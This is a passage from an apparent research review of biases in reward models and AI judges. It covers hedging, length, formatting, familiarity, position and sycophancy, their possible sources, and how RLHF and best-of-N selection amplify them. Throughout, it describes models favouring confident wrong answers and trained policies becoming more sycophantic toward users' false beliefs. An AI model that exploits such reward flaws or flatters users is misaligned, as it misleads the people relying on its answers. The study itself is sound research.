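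In ordinary collections of answers, longer ones still tend to score higher. On a standard test set, the correlation between length and reward was between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four newer models and 0.61 for the OpenAssistant one. A model can penalise padding and still show such a correlation if the longer answers in the collection are better. Similarly, Reber and colleagues found that simple comparisons of averages gave much larger effects of length than RATE did in an earlier group of leading reward models. They concluded that the reported bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of those comparisons.

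This also complicates claims that a reward model has improved. The study included the model that Park, Jwa and colleagues had trained to be less biased. RATE suggested that the training had reduced its length bias by less than the simple comparison implied, and may have made it penalise complex writing.

### Removing a cue from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases without retraining the models. Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. Their method treats a cue as a direction in the space of all such lists.

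1. Take many pairs of texts with and without the cue, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answers. Record the activations at the end of each text.
2. Subtract the average for the texts without the cue from the average for the texts with it, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p.
3. For a new answer with activations h, work out how far h extends along p and subtract that part:

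h_new = h − α(p·h)p.

With α = 1, h_new has no component along p. The model's last layer scores h_new instead of h. If that layer computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w, the correction changes the score by −α(p·h)(w·p), so it has no effect when w·p = 0. The correction also deletes any useful information along p.

The correction nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging. Hedging the right answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After the correction, it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for every model, except for two that became slightly more accurate. The models still preferred direct answers when they had ranked the answers correctly, but mostly came to prefer hedged ones when they hadn't. The gap between padded and normal solutions also shrank for all five models, from 34 points to 1 for the OpenAssistant model and from 25 to 6 for AllenAI's.

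When Fein and colleagues combined the corrections for hedging, length and position, average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the hedging correction changed a model's preference on this test, the newly preferred answer tended to sound less certain, according to ratings by GPT-5.1. So the hedging direction captured more than the one phrase they had used to find it.

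Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model ranked correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this in most cases, but it also made models less likely to accept the user's suggestion when it was right. On BigBench, Skywork Qwen 8B sided with wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. On questions it had originally got wrong, it accepted correct suggestions 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%.

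A user's opinion is often good evidence, so training may lead a reward model to represent agreement with the user together with signs of correctness. The same could be true of a confident tone if confident answers were usually right. Removing the hedging direction had few side effects, which suggests that it gave these models little useful information, at least on short factual questions.

### Fluency

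The tests of fluency mostly concern spelling and layout. Reward models penalise typos, as the misspelled film review shows. In the automated search, Wang and colleagues found that minor spelling mistakes lowered Skywork Llama 8B's score by 0.40 points and repeated words lowered it by 0.76. But extra spaces between words raised the score by 0.91 points, and triple spaces by 0.41. The AI judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

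These figures come from one topic, the assistant's political opinions, and from small batches that guided the search. In later checks, the preference for triple spacing appeared on most but not all conversational topics. Typos and odd spacing both make a text harder for people to read, so a reward model that penalises typos but rewards odd spacing isn't tracking readability.

None of these tests shows whether polished writing helps a false answer beat a true one. For AI judges, the closest evidence is Wu and Aji's finding that GPT-4 gave ungrammatical answers lower accuracy scores.

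### Familiarity

Several studies have tested whether models give higher scores to text that is easy for them to predict. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with the observation that AI judges favour their own answers, and used votes from Chatbot Arena as a baseline. GPT-4's judgments matched the voters' 94.5% of the time when voters had preferred GPT-4's answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the rival's.

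Wataoka and colleagues suspected that AI judges prefer their own answers because those answers have low perplexity, meaning the judge can predict the text easily. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and human voters chose each answer. Four of six older open models favoured the low-perplexity answer more strongly than the voters did, and so did the newer Llama models they tested. For most of the older models, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. They left out GPT-4 because its perplexities weren't available, so its preference for its own answers may have another cause.

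The human baseline makes this stronger evidence than a simple correlation, because voters should also have favoured predictable answers if those answers were merely better. But models tend to assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones, so a judge that favours predictable answers may partly be using its knowledge. To show that familiarity misleads judges, researchers would need to make false claims predictable, or true ones surprising, and see whether the verdicts change.

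Translation offers a partial test because it can change how familiar a text is without changing its meaning. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges a right and a wrong answer to the same exam question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges favoured the English answer whether it was right or wrong.

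They then tested whether perplexity could explain this. One regression predicted a judge's preference from the difference in perplexity alone, and another added the languages of the two answers. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and perplexity was around −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Language explained some of the rest, with the largest contribution for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and a much smaller one for Chinese.

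Language bias is therefore not just a preference for low perplexity. However, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 fit each answer to the judge's usual phrasing before measuring perplexity, and they warn that errors in this step could exaggerate the role of language relative to perplexity. Two of the judges also did little better than chance on questions in Yoruba and Swahili, so some of the bias may have arisen because the English answer was the only one they could assess.

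Reward models show a weaker preference of a similar kind. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was for one language model relative to the median for a panel of others, which separates that model's style from text that is predictable for every model. Across 4,800 answers, the correlation between this measure and reward had an average strength of about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and style. Some correlations were negative, so reward models penalise some styles and favour others. Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction can't fix this, because style is too entangled with content.

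Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to 256,000, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did the same for the "best" and "worst" thing. They measured a word's familiarity by how common it is in English, and more common words tended to score higher. They compare this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them more often.

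Positive words are also more common, which explains much of the pattern for the positive questions. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive or negative each word was, common words still scored significantly higher in 2 of the 10 models for the "best" thing, 5 for the "greatest" and 8 for the "worst". The mere-exposure effect also concerns liking, whereas the illusory truth effect concerns belief. These questions have no factually correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether common wording makes a claim seem true to a reward model.

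Park, Jwa and colleagues found that when an instruction touched on a well-known fact or saying, AI judges tended to favour an answer that repeated the familiar version over one that did what the instruction asked. Their test cases were hand-picked to expose such errors, so they show that the errors occur but not how often.

### Which biases resemble human ones

Some biases in these models, such as the preference for triple spacing and the effect of an option's position in a list, have no obvious link to human shortcuts. To test the effect of position, Fein and colleagues listed possible answers in the question and moved the right one from first place to last. On mathematics questions, this changed accuracy by 37 points for the OpenAssistant model, which favoured the last option, and by 24 points for Skywork Llama 8B, which favoured the first. On BigBench, Skywork Llama 8B showed no difference.

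People are affected by order too, and some Arena voters favoured the answer on the left. But unlike a confident tone, an answer's position doesn't suggest that it is true. The reward models also differed in which position they scored higher, which would be surprising if they had all learned the bias from similar human votes. Researchers usually control for position bias in AI judges by showing them each pair in both orders.

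A resemblance to a human bias can also be superficial. Christian and colleagues found that most of the reward models distinguished more finely among positive words when asked for the best or greatest thing, and half of them distinguished more finely among negative words when asked for the worst thing. They compare this to a framing effect in people, who focus on a holiday's attractions when asked which trip to choose and on its drawbacks when asked which to cancel. But the two holiday questions are about the same decision, whereas the best and worst things are different, so a reward model that paid more attention to negative words when asked for the worst thing might just be answering the question.

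### Misjudging correctness or giving it less weight

Most of these tests record only which answer wins, so they can't show whether a judge misjudged correctness or gave more weight to something else. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by asking judges about individual qualities as well as the overall winner. It gave 21 AI judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy.

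Even when two judges chose different winners, they gave the same verdict on an individual quality 83.6% of the time. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all of them found the second plan more specific. Seven human raters, tested on 21 selected pairs, also agreed more often on qualities (92.8%) than on the winner (57.6%).

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality. The weights differed between judges, but each judge's weights were similar across different halves of the data. Learning new weights from labelled examples, while leaving the judges' assessments of each quality unchanged, raised agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. A good part of AI judges' apparent error may therefore come from weighting the qualities differently.

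Correctness is an exception to the general agreement. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about which answer was more factually accurate and 66.0% about which had the more correct final answer. This fits the idea that correctness is harder to assess than detail or clarity, and such difficulty is one of the conditions for substitution. But accuracy also strongly influences which answer a judge prefers, so judges that choose different winners will often disagree about accuracy, and this selection partly explains the low agreement. A halo effect could also lower agreement, if judges rate an answer as more accurate because they prefer it.

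Cao and colleagues didn't alter the answers, so their study can't show what made one seem more accurate. Judges could agree on accuracy because a confident tone misled them all in the same way. A better test would combine the two methods by adding hedges to one answer in each pair and checking whether judges change their verdict on its accuracy or only their choice of winner.

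## Studies that trace reward flaws to labels, pretraining or the learning method

Reward models share some biases with people but may not have learned them from people. A reward model could also get a bias from the language model it was built on, or from the tendency of neural networks to rely on features that are easy to detect. Experiments show that labels can create or remove a reward model's preference for formatting, and that reward models can inherit preferences from the underlying language model. None of these studies traces a preference for confident or fluent wording to mistakes by human raters.

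The best evidence comes from studies that change one possible source of a bias and keep the others the same. If the labels cause the bias, training the same underlying model on different labels should change it. If pretraining causes it, reward models trained on the same labels but built from different pretrained models should differ in that bias.

### Comparing reward models with their labels

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested reward models on five cues: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed, as far as possible, only in one cue. For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the cues, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions were technical.

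The cues' average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cues in 2,500 examples from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four reward models in the study. The table compares this sample with the matched pairs.

| Cue | Training labels favoured the answer with the cue, when only one had it | People chose the version with more of the cue | Reward models chose it |
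|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and structure | 65.5% | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Length | Not applicable | 33.7% | 60.1% |

A reward model may copy its labels, giving a cue about as much weight as they do. It may exaggerate them, giving the cue more weight in the same direction. Or it may over-generalize, rewarding a cue everywhere because the labels favour it in answers that are better for other reasons. The three cues in the table seem to need different explanations.

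The reward models' treatment of jargon looks most like copying from the training labels. The labels showed barely any preference for jargon, and the reward models were close to neutral. The models disagreed with people mainly because the new raters disliked jargon much more than the labels indicated.

For lists, the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% needn't mean exaggeration, because the two figures aren't comparable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, winning 65.5% of comparisons corresponds to a score advantage of 0.64. A reward model that added exactly 0.64 points for a list would score the list higher in every pair that differed in nothing else. People also liked the structured versions about as much as the models did, so there may be no error to explain.

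The reward models' preference for length is harder to attribute to copying from the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new raters' choices. Those raters usually chose the shorter version, so the correlation was presumably negative, yet the reward models tended to favour the longer one. Over-generalization could explain this if the labels favoured longer answers on some kinds of question and the models applied that pattern to others. The preference could also have been present before the models were trained on any labels.

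Most of the training labels that Bharadwaj and colleagues call human choices came from machines. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that another reward model, ArmoRM, ranked 59,539 of the original 81,973 pairs, and GPT-4 judged 8,504. Only 13,930 pairs, or 17%, had human labels. In 6,709 of those, a rule chose the refusal if the request was harmful and the compliant answer if it was harmless. In the other 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the total, the winner depended on people's ratings of how helpful the answers were. The reward models learned from a slightly different later version of the dataset, so the exact shares may differ.

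The 65.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about human raters. It may not reflect a preference for lists in ArmoRM either, since ArmoRM chose the version with a list only 50.5% of the time in a separate test on matched pairs. Half of the pairs ArmoRM ranked were mathematics problems, and good solutions to these may often use numbered steps. If so, the labels could favour lists because better answers contain them more often.

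The study also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They chose the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, so it isn't safe to assume that judges and reward models behave alike, let alone for the same reason.

### Adding and removing biased examples

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the separate test of ArmoRM in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took answers with a certain kind of formatting or tone, removed only that feature, and recorded how often a model preferred the original. They also counted how often each feature appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of several preference datasets. For two models, the table compares the test results with the training data. "Yes" means that the feature was more common in preferred answers than in rejected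 ones.

| Feature | FsfairX: labels favoured it | FsfairX chose it | Zephyr: labels favoured it | Zephyr chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | Yes | 95.5% | Yes | 37.5% |
| Lists | Yes | 68.5% | Yes | 50.0% |
| Links | Yes | 64.5% | Yes | 58.0% |
| Affirmative tone | Yes | 59.5% | No | 21.0% |
| Emojis | No | 15.0% | Yes | 26.5% |
| Exclamation marks | No | 28.5% | No | 72.0% |

FsfairX, an ordinary reward model, matched the direction of its labels on all six features, even where the data differed only slightly. Emojis, for example, appeared in 0.49% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones. Zephyr, a language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), clearly matched its labels on only two features. DPO adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so Zhang and colleagues calculated Zephyr's implied reward by comparing an answer's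 probability before and after that training. They describe Zephyr's preference for exclamation marks as consistent with its data, but their own counts show the opposite pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether labels can cause a bias. They deleted every pair containing bold text or a list from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. A reward model trained without the extra pairs chose the version with a list 51.0% of the time. When the extra pairs made up 0.14% of the data, perhaps a hundred pairs or fewer, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold text, making up 0.7% of the data with such pairs raised the figure from 57.5% to 88.0%.

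This shows that a reward model can learn a bias from little data if nothing in the rest of the data contradicts it. Each added pair differed only in formatting, so only formatting could explain the label, and the deletions had removed any counterexamples. Ordinary preference data are much messier, so a few hundred votes for confident but wrong answers might have far less effect among thousands of votes for answers that were confident and right.

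Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite test by deleting the pairs that contained bold text or lists. A reward model trained on all the data chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. After the deletion, the figures were 49.0% and 52.5%, so the model had lost its preference for formatting. Deleting 57% of the pairs also made the model worse in general, but it still scored 92.2% on an easy test of chat answers. In this case the labels were clearly the main source of the preference, although they came from GPT-4 rather than people.

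Zhang and colleagues suggest that some bias remains after such deletions, because the model in the first experiment still chose bold text 57.5% of the time. With 200 test pairs, that is barely distinguishable from an even split, and the figure in the later experiment was 49.0%, slightly below half. Better evidence of a leftover preference is that when they used the first model to train a chatbot that already wrote many lists and much bold text, the chatbot used even more of both.

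Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct biases by adding training examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer contained a given cue and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each cue. For lists and jargon, they also included ordinary examples to keep the cue's frequency realistic.

The models chose vague answers 29.8 percentage points less often, answers with jargon 25.8 points less often and longer answers 15.2 points less often. Their scores on a general test hardly changed. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance. For lists and sycophancy, disagreement appeared to rise slightly. The models hadn't favoured these two cues more than people did, so pushing them away from these overcorrected.

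This design risks overcorrection because the added pairs teach a model that the cue is bad rather than irrelevant. The results also provide little evidence about where a bias came from, since new labels can weaken a preference whether it began in pretraining or with older labels.

### When a reward model disagrees with its labels

Reward models can disagree with the human labels they were trained on, so they don't simply copy raters. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAssistant reward models trained on the same datasets, except that one was also trained on a set of about 160,800 human comparisons from Anthropic. The model trained without that set agreed with 57% of its labels. The model trained with it agreed with 74%, and preferred the answer people had rejected in the other 26% of pairs. On 8% of all pairs, the first model agreed with the label and the second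 didn't.

Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. Part of it is probably desirable, because the labels are noisy and a reward model that reproduced every label would also reproduce the raters' mistakes. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its ratings showed no difference on 73% of pairs. In the rest, its preference matched 86% of the human labels that both reward models had matched, but only 34% of those that neither had matched.

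The agreement between the later reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could also come from a shared bias. Revel and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have given both models a similar standard of helpfulness, but they couldn't test this without access to the pretraining data.

GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features, including eloquence. A regression estimated that eloquence added 1.40 points to the reward before the model trained on the human comparisons and 0.81 points afterwards. Training on these labels therefore seems to have weakened an existing tendency to score eloquent texts higher. That tendency may not have come from pretraining, because the earlier datasets also contained preferences. The regression also can't fully separate eloquence from other qualities. When Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs, changes in eloquence had no significant effect on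 whether the reward model agreed with the labels.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it may already have leanings before it is trained on any ratings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They extended the earlier test of one-word replies, using 54 versions of questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

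The base models had the same difference before anyone turned them into reward models. To measure it, Christian and colleagues treated the gap between two language models as if it were a reward. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the word's score is

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The first factor gives little weight to words that neither model is likely to produce. The second is positive when Llama assigns the word a higher probability than Gemma does. On a prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

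They then trained their own reward models from one small Llama model and one small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. The two differed most at the start, and the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training before leveling off. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 preference pairs. Even with that much data, a similar gap remained between reward models based on Qwen, another model family, and those based on Llama or Gemma. A large gap also remained between reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

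This is the most direct evidence that labels don't explain every preference, since the same labels produced different reward models. But the preferences concern values, on questions with no correct answer. Preference data may contain little about whether freedom is greater than love, so the base model has a lot of influence. Length and tone vary in almost every comparison, so labels might override a base model's leanings on them much sooner. Training reward models from two base models on the same data and comparing how they score hedged and direct answers would test this.

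A second inherited bias resembles a preference for familiar text. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour answers written by their own base model. This preference remained when comparing reward models with similar training data, so the labels don't fully explain it. The labels still matter, since reward models trained on preferences over answers from the Tulu models favoured Tulu's answers more strongly.

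In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) finetuned two language models, OLMo and T5, each three times on its own set of instructions with example answers and three times on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and framing. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instructions. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028.

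Even the higher score indicates a lot of overlap, so pretraining had a detectable effect on a model's behavior but didn't determine it. OLMo and T5 also have different designs, and this experiment can't separate the effects of design from those of the pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models, which are more alike. But their experiments used example answers rather than preferences and didn't test reward models.

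### Two model families followed through training

If preference data favour familiar writing, as the typicality bias hypothesis holds, training on such data might teach a model both to write predictably and to prefer predictable writing as a judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. It compared the base models with versions taken after training on example answers, after DPO and, for OLMo-2, after a final round of reinforcement learning.

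Each version wrote very short stories for ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable the stories were using the other family's base model, which had not written them. By this measure, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than their base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising. Nearly all of this change had occurred by the end of the first training stage, when the models imitated example answers and preference labels had not yet been used, so those labels can't be the main cause. However, the stories became still more predictable after DPO when measured with each family's own trained model.

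Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one was as much as one percentage point above its base model's. These estimates are uncertain because there were only ten prompts, and the true increase could be as large as 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on pairs with the widest differences. Length preferences changed more, as Zephyr came to favor longer stories more strongly and OLMo-2 shorter ones.

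A model can therefore learn to write more predictably without learning to reward predictable writing, so one bias may not explain both. The study doesn't test whether models inherit a bias from human raters, because GPT-4 produced Zephyr's preference labels. It also measured preferences in fiction, so it couldn't show whether familiarity makes false claims look true. Each pair compared stories from different training stages, which makes a preference for predictability hard to distinguish from a preference for better-trained models' writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs that differed only in predictability, but some of the less predictable stories stopped making sense.

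The judges did worse when asked about creativity. All the base models and trained versions could distinguish a story from a scrambled version of it when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, none of the trained versions could do so reliably, and one Zephyr version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". That would closely resemble attribute substitution, but raters probably didn't teach it to prefer scrambled text.

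### Shortcut learning

The third possible source is the way neural networks learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

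All the labels in this experiment were correct. Position and shape both predicted them perfectly, and nothing in the data favoured the rule the researchers intended. The same could happen to a reward model trained on labels from perfectly careful raters, if the answers they marked as better were usually both correct and confident. A test on similar answers wouldn't show whether the model had learned to reward correctness or confidence.

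Shape and position were equally good predictors, so the network could rely on either without doing worse in training. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network would rely on a worse predictor if it was easier to use. They separated a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In one set of experiments, the main feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times stronger.

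An ideal classifier would also make some use of the shortcut when the features are correlated. Hermann and colleagues therefore counted only the reliance beyond that:

shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − the ideal classifier's reliance.

Networks with several layers relied too much on the shortcut, and deeper networks relied on it more. Purely linear networks had little or no such bias. An image network likewise favoured a larger object over a smaller one that predicted the label better. These results show that a network can learn a bad rule from good labels, but because the tasks were small and artificial, they don't show how often reward models do.

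Availability is close to what Kahneman and Frederick meant by an accessible cue. In both cases, a feature gains more influence than its accuracy justifies because it is easy to use. Both kinds of error stay hidden while the cue and the target are correlated, and appear when that correlation fails, such as when a confident answer is wrong or a star moves to a new corner.

People and reward models are less alike in why they make the swap. A person who judges by tone saves the effort of looking up a date. An ordinary reward model saves nothing, because it does the same calculations on an answer whether its score depends on tone or on facts, though one that writes out its reasoning first could save some work by checking less. People make the swap while judging and may drop it after a warning, whereas a reward model learns its shortcut in training and usually keeps it until someone retrains or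 modifies it.

A reward model is trained to predict raters' labels, not correctness, so reproducing a rater's substitution isn't a failure to detect it. If raters chose a confident answer that wrongly said the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and the model learned to prefer that answer too, the raters made the substitution. If raters checked the date and chose the answer that said 1869, but confident answers usually won elsewhere in the data, a reward model that prefers the 1859 answer has learned a shortcut that the raters didn't use.

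Telling these cases apart requires two sets of labels for the same answers, one from raters working at normal speed and one from people who verified every claim. Researchers could then train reward models on each set, using more than one base model. If a preference for confident errors appeared only with the normal-speed labels, it would come from the raters. If it appeared with both sets but only in some base models, that would point to pretraining. If it appeared in every case, the most likely cause would be shortcut learning or something all the base models had in common. Adding verified examples in which the hedged answer was right and the confident one wrong would help to decide between those two, because such counterexamples should weaken a shortcut. However, they might also weaken a preference from pretraining.

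## Does training enlarge rating biases? Theory, experiments and a deployed case

Training can enlarge or shrink a bias in ratings. In theory, a trait becomes more common if the starting model's answers with that trait tend to score higher than its answers without it, and hard enough training can turn a small preference into a large one. Experiments on agreement with users mostly fit this theory, although in one, sycophancy rose after training on data that didn't favour agreement. The best-known evidence that training makes wrong answers more convincing comes from a study with serious flaws in its training set-up.

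### How training changes the mix of answers

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes a trait more common. They studied agreement with false beliefs, but the mathematics applies equally to a confident tone.

For each prompt x, the ideal trained policy π balances its score against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It maximises

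E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y, π_base is the starting model, and KL measures how far π has moved from it. A larger β weakens the penalty and so means more optimization pressure. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty, which reverses its meaning.)

At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires r − (1/β) log(π/π_base) to be the same for every answer, which gives

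π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Real training only approximates this result.

Now let g be 1 for answers that have a certain trait and 0 for the rest. The change in how often the trait appears is

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. So the trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries with e^(βr). If a share p of the starting model's answers have the trait, the same change can be written as

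p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers with the trait and m₀ is the average among the others. The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the starting model always or never shows the trait, so a policy that never hedged to begin with won't change.

### A small preference in the Suez example

Suppose a model, asked when the Suez Canal opened, gives two answers equally often. One is confident and wrong ("It opened in 1859"), and the other is hedged and right ("I think it was 1869"). Suppose too that raters slightly prefer confidence and can barely tell which answer is right. They pick the confident answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally correct, and the correct answer 52% of the time when two answers sound equally sure.

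In log-odds, the preference for confidence is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, and the preference for correctness is ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. If the two add, the confident wrong answer scores 0.12 higher than the less confident correct answer, and training multiplies its odds by e^(0.12β). If the raters check more facts and pick the correct answer 70% of the time when tone is equal, the preference for correctness rises to 0.85, and the confident wrong answer scores 0.65 lower than the correct one.

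| Optimization pressure | Share of confident wrong answers, raters who mostly guess | Share of confident wrong answers, raters who check more |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 53% | 34% |
| β = 5 | 65% | 4% |
| β = 10 | 77% | Below 1% |

At β = 1, the model gives the confident wrong answer as often as the raters would choose it in a direct comparison. Higher values of β exaggerate the raters' preference. The raters like confidence equally in both columns, so better checking alone can reverse the effect of training. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

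The example makes a bad result more likely, because the model can't give a confident right answer. Suppose instead that the model's answers are at first split equally among the four combinations of tone and correctness, and that the raters mostly guess. At β = 10, right answers rise from 50% to 69% and confident answers from 50% to 88%. Confident wrong answers barely increase, from 25% to 27% of all answers. But the share of wrong answers that sound confident also rises from 50% to 88%. A developer who measured only accuracy would see an improvement, but users would have lost most of the hedges that might have warned them of an error.

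### From raters' votes to a gap in reward

The worked example assumes that raters' preferences carry over directly to the scores. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They convert the raters' preference in each pair into log-odds and average the results over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the gap between the mean scores of the agreeing and correcting answers. Under weak optimization pressure, the sign of that gap determines whether agreement grows or shrinks.

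Real raters won't fit the formula exactly. In that case, the gap in mean scores is still at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where B is the raters' average log-odds, ε is the reward model's average error in predicting their choices on these pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The guarantee is easy to lose. With δ = 0.1, an average error of 2 percentage points subtracts 0.22, which is more than the whole 0.20 that a 55% preference contributes.

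Training can also make agreement rarer even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09 because the absurd answers lose so heavily. Very weak training would therefore make agreement slightly rarer.

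Stronger training would increase agreement instead. Once β passes about 0.1, the absurd answers have lost so much probability that the result depends mainly on the ordinary agreeing answers. At β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to 57%. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which agreeing answers score higher on average but strong training favors a few excellent corrections. The average score gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only when training is weak.

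### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy, by generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For this method, known as best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how often a trait appears is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking matter.

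Selection depends on how the candidates' scores rank, not on the size of the gap between them. In the two-answer Suez example, the confident wrong answer is selected whenever it appears among the N candidates. With four candidates, that happens 94% of the time, even though its score advantage is only 0.12. Real answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so a small preference for tone would usually have a much weaker effect than in this example. Rejection sampling starts with the same kind of selection.

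### Testing the theory on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a false belief. They took factual questions and added a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

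Agreeing answers had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. A reward model therefore favors errors on many prompts, though it usually scores corrections higher.

The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts. The instruction to agree included a ban on acknowledging that the user could be wrong, which probably made the model's answers sound more confident. Shapira and colleagues warn that some of the gap may come from a preference for assertive or encouraging writing. The 30% to 40% figure could therefore partly measure the effect of tone.

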